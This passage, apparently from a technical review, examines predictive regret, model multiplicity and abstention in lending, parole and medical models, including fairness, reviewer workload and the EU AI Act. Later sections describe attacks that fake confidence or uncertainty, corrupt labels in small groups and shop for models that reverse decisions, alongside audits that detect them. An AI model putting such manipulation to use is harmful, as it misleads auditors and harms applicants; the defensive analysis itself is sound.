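Haghighat and colleagues report that this often brings disagreement close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive. But the models then agree partly because they all learned from the same validation labels. Suppose one model predicts 10% for the lender's small group, another predicts 30%, and the validation set has ten members of the group. If the true risk is 20%, at most one of the ten defaults in 38% of label draws, and the lender lowers the higher prediction. In 32% of draws, at least three default, and the lender raises the lower prediction. Either way, the predictions move closer together, but the level they move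 toward depends on which labels happened to be drawn.

Reconciliation can't correct an error that all the models share, because they don't disagree about it. Haghighat and colleagues use local patching to address shared errors. This method uses the validation cases most similar to a new case. If a model's predictions for those cases are mostly too high or mostly too low, local patching shifts the model's prediction for the new case, provided the shift doesn't increase the error on the similar cases.

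A third method, outlier correction, flips a training label when the models confidently predict the opposite. This makes sense for labels that were recorded wrongly, but it could be harmful where outcomes depend on chance. Suppose 400 applicants each have a 5% risk of default and 20 of them default. If the lender treats a default as an outlier whenever the average predicted risk is below 10%, it will relabel all 20 as repayments. Retrained models would all predict zero risk, and estimated predictive regret would be zero too.

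### Resampling whole rows

Resampling whole rows, as Riley and colleagues and Cavus did, varies who is in the dataset as well as how their outcomes turned out. If X stands for the features of everyone in the training data, the total variance of a prediction across new samples is

Var(p̂) = E[Var(p̂ | X)] + Var(E[p̂ | X]).

The term E[Var(p̂ | X)] is predictive regret, averaged over the sets of people the lender might have had. The term Var(E[p̂ | X]) measures how much the average prediction depends on who those people are.

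This dependence is zero for the lender's two groups, where the average prediction is 20% regardless of who is in the data. Row resampling still gives a variance about 7% higher for the small group, because resampling makes the group's size vary around 16. The difference can be larger when the model has the wrong form, because the model's fit then depends on which people are in the data.

Row resampling doesn't use the model's predicted probabilities, so it avoids the circularity of Algorithm 1. A model that memorises labels would show some instability, because every resample leaves out some borrowers. But if none of the small group's 16 members defaulted, the members of that group in every resample all repaid, so the estimated variance is zero, as with Algorithm 1.

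A lender that plans to use the model in a new region with a different mix of applicants would learn more from resampling rows, though neither method simulates people unlike those already in the data.

Averaging the predictions of models trained on resampled data, a technique called bagging, can also make an unstable model more stable. For neural networks, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* cites earlier evidence that resampling may give no benefit beyond retraining with different random seeds.

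### Margin and local variability

That paper, from September 2026, combines confidence and local stability into a score for deciding which predictions to send to a human expert:

score = |average prediction − 1/2| − average change in prediction for nearby inputs.

If the models' average prediction is 85%, and small changes to the input move a model's prediction by 5 percentage points on average, the score is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The system accepts the prediction if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise asks the expert.

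In one experiment, researchers trained language models to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. They used the same training data but different random seeds, and kept 100 models whose error was within 3 percentage points of the best model's. The system could send up to about a third of cases to the expert. With a single model, the system failed to send the expert about 40% of the wrong predictions. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100, and most of the improvement came with the first ten.

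The paper also proves that a small ensemble's score will probably be close to that of the full set, but the bound is very loose. If each model's prediction stays within 10 percentage points of the average, one term of the bound alone requires about 3,000 models to match the score to within 0.01 with 95% probability. The experiment is better evidence that ten models can be enough.

Because all the models learn from the same labels, the score doesn't account for chance in those labels. Suppose 6 of the small group's 16 members happened to default. Every model might then predict 37.5%, and the score would be the same as if 150 of 400 had defaulted. The researchers note that models can agree and all be wrong. Like Chow's rule, the system would also send the expert a group whose odds are even and well estimated.

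### What each measure can miss

The table sets these measures side by side. It leaves out ambiguity, which concerns wrong records.

| Measure | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive regret | All training labels | Features and training procedure | About 300 refits, reusable for all applicants | Wrong model form; groups with no defaults |
| pNML regret | The new applicant's label | Training data and set of models | Two refits per applicant, or a formula | Wrong model form; confident extrapolation |
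| Excess risk | Held-out outcomes | The model in use | Held-out data and a second model | Errors in small groups |
| Rashomon-set disagreement | The choice among near-equal models | Training data and tolerance | Training or searching for many models | Luck in the labels; errors all the models share |
| Row resampling | People, with their features and labels | Training procedure | 200 to 1,000 refits, reusable | Groups with no defaults; people unlike those on file |
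| Margin minus local variability | Random seeds and small input changes | Training data | About ten models and many predictions per applicant | Luck in the labels; errors all the models share |

Comparing several models also doesn't help with the group of 16 borrowers that had no defaults but has a true risk of 20%. Models within the tolerance of 0.001 would predict between 0% and 2.6%, and models trained with different seeds would all predict about 0%. Besides pNML regret, held-out outcomes would reveal the problem fairly quickly, because there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten more borrowers from this group would default.

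## Who bears the cost of abstention and delayed decisions?

George and colleagues estimated regret using 13,026,081 home loans from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders. The data run from early 2020 to mid-2024. They trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on a random 75% of the loans. The model predicted whether the borrower would fall 30 days behind on payments, using 22 features known before the loan was made.

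Estimated regret was below 0.0001 for 98% of these loans, but the other 2% amounts to about 195,000 loans in the training data. The highest estimate was 0.022, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Regret was more likely to be high for borrowers with a recorded delinquency, meaning they had fallen behind on payments.

### Why delinquent borrowers have high regret

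This pattern could arise even if the model had as much data about risky borrowers as about safe ones. Suppose 90% of borrowers have a 2% risk of delinquency, 10% have a 20% risk, and the model has the same number of similar records for each borrower. The factor p(1 − p) alone makes regret about eight times as high for the riskier group, which accounts for 53% of the borrowers who fall behind.

Chance variation in the labels can also produce the pattern, because the regret estimate uses probabilities fitted to those labels. Take two groups of 16 borrowers, each with a true risk of 20%. If one borrower falls behind in the first group and six fall behind in the second, the estimated regrets are 0.0037 and 0.0146. Six of the seven delinquent borrowers then have the higher estimate, although true regret is 0.01 in both groups.

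But p(1 − p) alone cannot explain the highest regret values. It is never more than 0.25, so a regret of 0.022 implies an effective sample size of at most 0.25/0.022, or about 11. The least stable prediction varied as much as an average over about 11 or fewer similar loans, even though the model had nearly 10 million loans to learn from.

A lender could separate the two causes by dividing each borrower's estimated regret by p(1 − p) and comparing the results across groups. George and colleagues split the loans only by recorded delinquency, so their study does not show whether regret is higher for particular ages, incomes or ethnic groups. Their data also include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many borrowers may have missed payments for the same reason, and redrawing each label independently ignores any such correlation.

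### One cutoff for everyone

A lender that abstains whenever predictive regret exceeds a single cutoff will usually send some groups to a loan officer more often than others. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants. If predictive regret exceeds the cutoff for 30% of them and 2% of other applicants, the officer gets 300 recent immigrants and 180 others. Recent immigrants then make up 63% of the officer's cases, although they are 10% of applicants.

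*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every cutoff only if the score is independent of group membership. Regret rarely meets this condition, because groups differ in their risks and in how many similar people the training data contain. The lender could set a separate cutoff for each group, but it would have to accept less stable predictions for immigrants. Collecting more labels from immigrants would address the cause.

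Review by the officer can help or harm an applicant. Suppose the officer wrongly refuses 20% of the applicants whose risk is below the lender's 25% threshold. In a group with 16 records and a true risk of 20%, the model would refuse everyone in about 40% of label draws, so review halves the average chance of a wrong refusal. If another group also has 16 records but a true risk of 10%, the model would refuse everyone in only 7% of draws, so review nearly triples that chance. Both groups have regret above 0.001, so a cutoff at that level would send both to the officer.

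### Does abstention widen error gaps?

Abstention can improve a model's average accuracy and still leave some groups further behind. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on five datasets of images and text, using models that abstained when their confidence was low. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group with the lowest accuracy, but from 77% to 95% in the group with the next lowest.

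In a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the group the model classified least accurately fell as the model abstained more. This happens when a model assigns higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers. Suppose it classifies 40 of a group's 100 cases correctly, and 20 of those 40 are among the 30 cases with the lowest confidence. After it abstains on the 30, it is right on only 20 of the remaining 70, so accuracy falls from 40% to 29%.

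Shortcuts in the data can cause confident mistakes. One of the datasets contains chest X-rays, some showing fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition doctors may not have found yet.

Jones and colleagues did not test regret, but a regret cutoff could miss the same patients. If the shortcut is strong, models trained on nearly any draw of the labels would learn it, and their wrong predictions would look stable.

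Training models to do well on the worst-served group worked well as a remedy on these datasets. It made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, and a lender may not have that information.

Later work shows that the effect depends on the data and on which groups researchers compare. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' performance abstained on about 20% of cases overall. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11, a difference that a check by gender alone would have missed. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*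 (2026) similarly criticizes existing abstention methods because their evaluations usually cover broad groups and overlook small subgroups.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that withholds predictions that are uncertain or look discriminatory. On data about reoffending in Wisconsin, it narrowed the gaps in error rates between demographic groups. The gaps narrowed further when the method withheld every prediction that matched a general pattern of discrimination, without requiring a comparison with similar individuals to confirm the discrimination.

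### Conflicting predictions about prisoners

Since 2009, Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Prison staff use it when they assess people for parole or a change in sentence conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled data on 17,542 releases and looked for better models. They found 78 simple scoring models with similar error rates and similar gaps between groups.

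Two of these models chosen at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. Yet about 30% of people in the test data, or roughly 560 of 1,881, got conflicting predictions from the full set. These figures can both be true because one differing prediction is enough to create a conflict. If 77 models predict that someone will not reoffend and one predicts that they will, 97% of pairs still agree.

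Most of the conflicts concerned people close to the decision threshold. The study measures predictive multiplicity, not regret, because all the models learned from the same labels.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models, instead of abstaining. They argue that the person facing punishment should get the benefit of the doubt, because they usually cannot see the scoring rule and so cannot challenge it. The table converts their error rates into approximate numbers of people in the test data.

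| Method | Non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing RisCanvi model | 70 | 460 |
| One new scoring model, on average | 570 | 90 |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 370 | 170 |

Compared with a single new model, the lowest-score policy wrongly predicts reoffending for about 200 fewer people but misses about 80 more reoffenders. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, barely changes (70.6% against 70.0%), so the policy mainly shifts the harm of errors from prisoners to the public. Compared with the existing tool, however, it would label about 300 more non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend.

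The result also depends on how many models the prison service includes, because adding a model can lower someone's score but never raise it.

Human review does not necessarily undo the effects of a harsh prediction. Singh and Castillo mention reports of cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose release. Withholding the score would prevent this, but the prisoner would still have to wait for a decision, possibly in prison.

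### Workload and delay

Human workload depends on how many cases the model can handle well. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a system that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. It abstained on 1% of images, about 1,000 a month. They estimated that reviewing these would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000 images. The larger figure seems to assume ten seconds per image. At their estimate of one second for an easy image, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours.

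Abstention can leave experts with many more medical images to review. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for images of the digestive tract was 68.3% accurate on all cases at a different image resolution, and 85.2% accurate on the 25% of cases where it was most certain. If it predicted only for those cases, experts would have to review 750 of every 1,000 images, including roughly 470 that the model would have classified correctly. Even among the cases it kept, the model found only 61% of the abnormal ones.

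A small change in the cutoff can cause long delays when reviewers are nearly at capacity. Suppose a loan officer can review 20 applications a day. If applications arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time to a decision is 1/(20 − a) days, where a is the number arriving per day. That is about a fifth of a day with 15 arrivals, one day with 19, and five days with 19.8, while with 21 the backlog grows without limit.

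The model approves some applicants immediately, while others wait in a queue for an officer. In the earlier example, 63% of the people in the queue would be recent immigrants, and some might lose the home they wanted to buy before the officer reached their application.

### Are people better at these cases?

Bondi and colleagues tested people on the images where their system had abstained. They recruited 198 members of the public online and showed each of them 80 of these images, chosen so that the model was right on about half of them. Participants who were told nothing about the model were right 58.4% of the time, while individual volunteers in the original wildlife project had been about 96% accurate across all images. A designer who used the 96% figure to predict the benefit of abstention would greatly overestimate it.

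Participants also tended to make mistakes on the same images as the model. When they did not see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had classified wrongly, which is no better than guessing. The model was right on 57.7% of the images the system would pass on to a person. Weighting the participants' results by that figure gives a human accuracy of about 60%, so abstaining on these images would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points.

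The information people see also affects their accuracy. Participants' accuracy rose to 61.9% when they learned that the model had abstained but did not see its prediction. It fell to 41.9% when they saw only the prediction and the prediction was wrong.

Clinicians reacted differently in a later experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases from real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced predictions likely to mislead with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. All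 clinicians also treated three patients without AI.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level but did not reduce missed treatments. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI. When the model showed no prediction for a disease, some clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference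 reliably.

In one respect, the experiment probably makes abstention look better than it would in practice. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A regret cutoff would hide many more correct predictions and leave some wrong ones visible. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no real patients at risk.

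Withholding good predictions can also do harm. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, readers of difficult brain scans found 74.6% of strokes without AI and 90.6% with it, although the share of stroke-free scans they read correctly fell from 88.8% to 84.0%. The evidence is only indirect, because these were not scans on which a model had abstained. But it shows that a model can be useful on the kind of case where a cautious designer might withhold its predictions.

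### When the whole system gets worse

Abstention can lower a model's error rate while raising the number of people who get a wrong decision. Suppose a clinic's model sees 1,000 patients. It errs on 6% of 800 routine cases and 15% of 200 high-regret cases, for a total of 78 errors. The clinic then sends those 200 high-regret cases to doctors, who err on 25% of them. The model's selective error, its error rate on the cases it still decides, falls to 6%, but the clinic now makes 98 errors in total.

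The small group in this example has 100 patients, 80 of whom have high regret:

| Group | Patients | Sent to doctors | Error if the model decides everything | Selective error | Error of the clinic with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 120 | 7.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Small | 100 | 80 | 13.2% | 6.0% | 21.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 7.8% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

A fairness check on selective error would show no gap between the groups, even though the gap in the decisions patients receive has grown from 6 percentage points to nearly 13.

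The clinic needs to measure its doctors' error rate on the cases it plans to send them, while they know that the model has abstained. Their overall error rate of 10% might have misled the clinic into expecting an improvement, because at that rate they would make 20 errors on the 200 patients and the total would fall to 68.

If all errors are equally harmful, abstention reduces errors here only when doctors are wrong on fewer than 15% of these cases. If an error costs the equivalent of £1,000 and each review costs £50, including the harm from delay, abstention is worthwhile only when doctors are wrong on fewer than 10%. If missed treatments do more harm than unneeded ones, the clinic should count the two separately. A shift like the one among the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could then make outcomes worse even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

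### Individual performance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 15 requires accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that a single accuracy figure for a whole dataset is not enough, citing rules on documentation and instructions for users that mention accuracy or performance for "specific persons".

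The proposed measure is the conflict ratio, the share of comparably accurate models that disagree with the majority about a person. If 150 of 200 models would approve an applicant and 50 would refuse, the ratio is 0.25. The highest possible value is 0.5. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, could supply a tool that calculates the ratio for each new person. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, could then involve a human when the ratio is high.

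The Act does not require any of this or mention predictive multiplicity or regret, and Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to deployers goes beyond current obligations. The Act refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that results for groups are enough. The instructions for users must include this information only "when appropriate". Technical standards, which were unfinished when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote their paper, will determine much of what providers have to measure.

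Providers also have more time than the paper assumes. It says most high-risk duties start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later to regulated products, such as medical devices.

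Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments support varying the training data as well as the model's settings. In simulated data where half the cases had even odds, models trained on one fixed dataset missed much of the conflict between predictions. Training 200 models on resampled data gave results close to those from 10,000 models, each trained on a new dataset. But their definition of "comparably accurate" is generous. In a test on American survey data, it included any model above 67.6% accuracy, while the best model reached 77.6%.

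The conflict ratio also measures something different from regret. For a person with even odds and thousands of similar records, every model might predict close to 50%, some just above and some just below. Regret would then be tiny, but the conflict ratio would be near its maximum.

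## How do regret-based policies fail under unfamiliar data or manipulation?

Low regret means that new labels would lead to nearly the same prediction, but that prediction could still be wrong. Suppose a lender uses data on 30,000 past borrowers to predict default from one feature, the share of available credit a borrower uses. A third of the borrowers use almost none and have a true default risk of 40%, a third use about half and have a risk of 10%, and a third use nearly all and have a risk of 40%. A logistic regression on this feature can only predict a risk that steadily rises, falls or stays flat as credit use increases. The best fit here is flat, so the model predicts a 30% risk for everyone.

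The model predicts a 30% default risk for the middle group, three times the true risk, yet the prediction has a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point. With a 25% threshold, the lender refuses everyone in the group, and a new draw of labels would almost never change that. With 100 times as many records, the standard deviation would be a tenth as large, but the prediction would still be 30%. An overall calibration check would not reveal the error, because 30% of all borrowers do default. To find it, the lender has to check the middle group separately or fit a more flexible model, for example by adding the square of credit use as a feature.

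### Confident predictions far from the data

A wrong model form can do even more harm for applicants unlike anyone in the training data, and regret can be lowest for these people. In logistic regression, Q is p²(1 − p)² times leverage, which is the variance of the score, or logit. Take a model that predicts repayment from savings alone, with no constant term. An applicant with five times the savings of another then has five times the logit and 25 times the leverage:

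| | Familiar applicant | Unfamiliar applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 10 |
| Predicted chance of repayment | 88% | 99.995% |
| Leverage | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the logit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.00011 | 0.0000000005 |

As the prediction approaches 100%, p²(1 − p)² shrinks much faster than leverage grows. A lender that abstains when regret exceeds 0.0001 would send the familiar applicant to a loan officer and rely on the model for the unfamiliar one.

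If the refitted logits are normally distributed, the actual variance for the unfamiliar applicant is about 0.0000000008, so Algorithm 1 would also estimate almost no regret. The approximation behind Q therefore does not cause this failure. In a model like this, Q rises with savings until the predicted chance of repayment reaches about 82%, then falls towards zero.

The prediction itself could be badly wrong. If the chance of repayment levels off at 95% for people with large savings, 1 in 20 of them will default, while the model predicts about 1 in 22,000. The effective sample size is also misleading, because it rises from about 950 to about 88,000 even if the lender has no similar borrowers on file. The guarantee that George and colleagues prove for Q applies only to people in the training data, and their experiments do not test regret on unfamiliar data.

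### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to measure variance on the logit scale, which for logistic regression is leverage. It rises from 0.01 to 0.25 in the example, so a cutoff of 0.1 would catch the unfamiliar applicant. But the same cutoff would flag some groups that the lender knows well. For 400 borrowers with identical features and a default risk of 1%, leverage is 1/(400 × 0.01 × 0.99), which is also about 0.25, even though the group's predicted risk has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

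A separate test for unfamiliar inputs avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels and only measures how far an applicant's features are from the training data. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) lists two such measures, the distance to the nearest known cases and the Mahalanobis distance, among the common ways to decide when to abstain. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the features vary together. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. If savings average £20,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000, an applicant with £100,000 is eight standard deviations away. But the result depends on which features the lender includes, and an unusual value of a feature unrelated to repayment can cause a false alarm.

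Neither remedy helps when the applicants stay the same but their risks change. Suppose a recession raises the default risk in the lender's large group from 20% to 35%. Regret and leverage stay the same because the training data haven't changed, and the applicants still look familiar. Only new outcomes can reveal the change. About 70 outcomes would give the lender a 90% chance of detecting it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. The large group supplies 70 borrowers in about three days. But if defaults take a year to appear, the lender will have made thousands of loans by then, losing an average of 0.4 units on each. Missed first payments could give an earlier warning.

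Outcomes are most informative where the model is most confident. If the lender approves 20 applicants with very large savings and their true default risk is 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one defaults. If the model were right, that chance would be below 0.1%. A single default is therefore strong evidence against the model, provided the lender checks the model's most confident predictions separately.

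| Case | Regret | Logit variance | Test for unfamiliar inputs | New outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings far beyond the training data | Missed | Caught | Caught | Probably caught after a few dozen loans |
| Wrong model form for familiar applicants | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if the lender checks each group |
| Recession | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught after a delay |
| 400 safe borrowers with a 1% risk | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

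In the credit-use example, though, the lender refuses everyone in the middle group, so it would see no new outcomes for them unless it approved a few at random.

### Making errors look certain

Someone could also cause failures like these deliberately. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made slight changes to images that left a classifier's answers the same but made it more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones. Monitoring accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the attack. In one network designed to abstain, the attack raised the error rate on accepted images from 0.67% to about 8%. Ensembles were less affected than single networks, but their uncertainty estimates also became much worse.

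These results concern confidence scores on images, not regret. A loan application has far fewer details to alter than an image, and the lender can verify many of them. But a regret-based policy won't flag an applicant whose false information makes them look extremely safe, because predictions close to 100% have almost no regret. The lender still has to check stated income and savings.

A random audit of accepted cases would probably catch an attack as large as the one on the abstaining network. Suppose a hospital rechecks 50 randomly chosen cases that its model accepted and investigates if it finds at least two errors. It would investigate needlessly about 4% of the time if the error rate were 0.67%, and would detect the problem about 92% of the time if the rate were 8%. But if an attacker had altered only one accepted case in 1,000, the audit would include an altered case only about 5% of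 the time.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that the usual defence, training the model on altered inputs, gave little protection against their attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several versions of this defence on small photographs. Some made the model more accurate under attack but worse at ranking its answers by uncertainty. To keep the risk of error at 5% under attack, models trained with three of the existing methods had to abstain on 74% to 82% of images.

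Sournac and colleagues then trained a model to keep both its answers and its uncertainty stable when images change. Its accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best existing method. The average rate of errors that the model failed to withhold was also lower, at 6.5% compared with 7.7%. They did not test regret either.

### Forcing the model to abstain

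An attacker may instead want the model to look uncertain. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an attack that makes every prediction look unreliable, so that people disregard the system. It implements only the opposite attack, which creates false certainty. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) mentions two early defences against attacks on calibration. One trains the model on inputs altered to make its confidence as misleading as possible, and the other rescales low confidence scores afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which corrupted training data made a system hand many more cases to its fallback, such as human review.

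Such an attack could easily overload reviewers who have little spare capacity. If the loan officer who can review 20 applications a day already gets 19, two unnecessary referrals a day would add one application to the backlog every day, and applicants who need a review would wait longer and longer.

A strict limit on abstentions would protect the officer, but once the lender reached it, the model would have to decide cases it should leave to a person. The limit works better as an alarm. If the lender normally refers 5% of 300 daily applications, it should expect about 15 referrals a day, with a standard deviation of about 4. A day with 30 referrals would be a good reason to investigate and bring in more reviewers. A recession or a new advertising campaign could also cause such a jump, so the alarm alone doesn't prove an attack.

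### Wrong labels in small groups

Regret-guided labelling directs the lender to groups with few records, where a few wrong labels can do the most damage. Suppose 3 of the small group's 16 members defaulted, and the lender collects 16 more labels that should include another 3 defaults. If four repayments are recorded as defaults, whether by mistake or fraud, the group's predicted risk becomes 10/32, or 31%, instead of 19%. The lender then refuses the whole group. In the large group, the same four errors would raise the predicted risk by only one percentage point.

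Estimated regret would fall from 0.0095 to 0.0067 as the corrupted labels came in, so the lender would see apparent progress instead of a warning. If the errors hid the three new defaults instead, estimated regret would fall to 0.0027. Correct labels would give 0.0048, so the wrong labels would make the prediction look more stable.

Because these groups are small, the lender can often recheck every new label before it changes a decision. Rechecking five of the 16 at random would find at least one of the four errors 82% of the time. The lender should recheck against an independent source, such as bank statements, because a dishonest broker who supplied the labels could confirm them. Limiting how many of a group's labels come from any one source also helps.

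### Abstaining on unwanted applicants

The lender itself may be dishonest. It can label predictions uncertain for people it doesn't want to serve, then put those people through a slow or demanding review instead of openly refusing them. Rabanser and colleagues showed that a lender could build a model that reports this false uncertainty without losing accuracy. In a test on loan data, they lowered a neural network's confidence for people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. These applicants made up about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after, and accuracy for the targeted applicants stayed at about 94%.

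A calibration check can expose this manipulation, because the altered model was meant to show only about 60% confidence in predictions that were right 94% of the time. That implies a gap of about 34 percentage points, but the measured gap at that confidence level was 11, probably because other applicants with truly uncertain predictions fell in the same range. An auditor should therefore also check calibration separately for groups that the lender might want to avoid.

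To stop the lender from faking the check, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving the result of a calculation without revealing the data behind it. The auditor provides cases with known outcomes, and the lender proves that its model's calibration error on them is below an agreed limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and 333 seconds per case for a large image model, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the first and almost four days for the second. The check becomes unreliable if the auditor's data include few of the targeted people, and a model can also be badly calibrated without deliberate manipulation.

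Verifiable calibration would not prevent the same abuse of a regret cutoff. An auditor can use outcomes to show that a stated confidence of 60% is too low, but not to check whether a regret of 0.01 is too high. The lender might not have to tamper with the model either. If it never collects records from a group, regret for that group really will be high, and the group's predictions may still be well calibrated. Accurate predictions among the withheld cases would not prove abuse, because a regret cutoff applied honestly also withholds many correct predictions. An auditor would need the training data and code to recalculate regret, and would also have to find out why the lender has so few records for the group.

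An auditor can more easily check what happens to applicants by comparing how often the lender refers each group for review, how long people wait and how many get a loan. A deadline for decisions would limit the harm from delay, whatever score the lender uses. A cap on referrals from each group would make abuse harder, but it could force the model to decide cases in groups where it actually lacks data.

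### Choosing a model to get the desired answer

Even with honest labels and inputs, a lender can train many models and keep the one that gives the answer it wants. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh et al., 2026) measured how often this could change a decision. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, it compared a reference model with models whose squared error was at most 1% higher. For 48.5% of the test applicants, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. Also requiring good ranking, good calibration and no significant worsening of the gap in favourable decisions between groups lowered the share to 35.0%. On a dataset of about 10,000 credit applications, the same requirements lowered it from 12.8% to 9.3%.

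Recalibrating a model gives the lender another choice to exploit. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) tested three recalibration methods on nine credit datasets. In five of them, recalibration made models that perform almost equally well agree more often. In two small datasets, with 1,000 and 1,319 records, it increased both calibration error and disagreement. Cavus attributes this to overfitting, because only 200 to 264 cases were available for recalibration. He argues that a lender could use such choices to steer individual decisions, but he doesn't test this.

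In the German data, Chou and colleagues found that the share of reversible decisions rose by 9.5 percentage points when they removed the calibration check and kept the others, so the check reduced the scope for manipulation. Cavus also cites this result but reverses it, saying that calibration checks increased that scope by 9.5 points.

Neither paper studies regret, but a lender could manipulate regret in a similar way. Regret depends on the training procedure, so the lender could look for a procedure that puts a particular applicant above or below the cutoff. An auditor with the final code and data could reproduce the regret estimate without learning which procedures the lender had tried and discarded.

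For one-off analyses, Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, or committing to a plan for choosing the model before seeing any results. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found no area that required it. For models in continuous use, they recommend keeping dated versions so that a reviewer can judge a disputed decision by the model that made it. A lender with a regret policy would also need to record its cutoff, the number of label redraws and the random seed, because an applicant close to the cutoff could fall on either side by chance.
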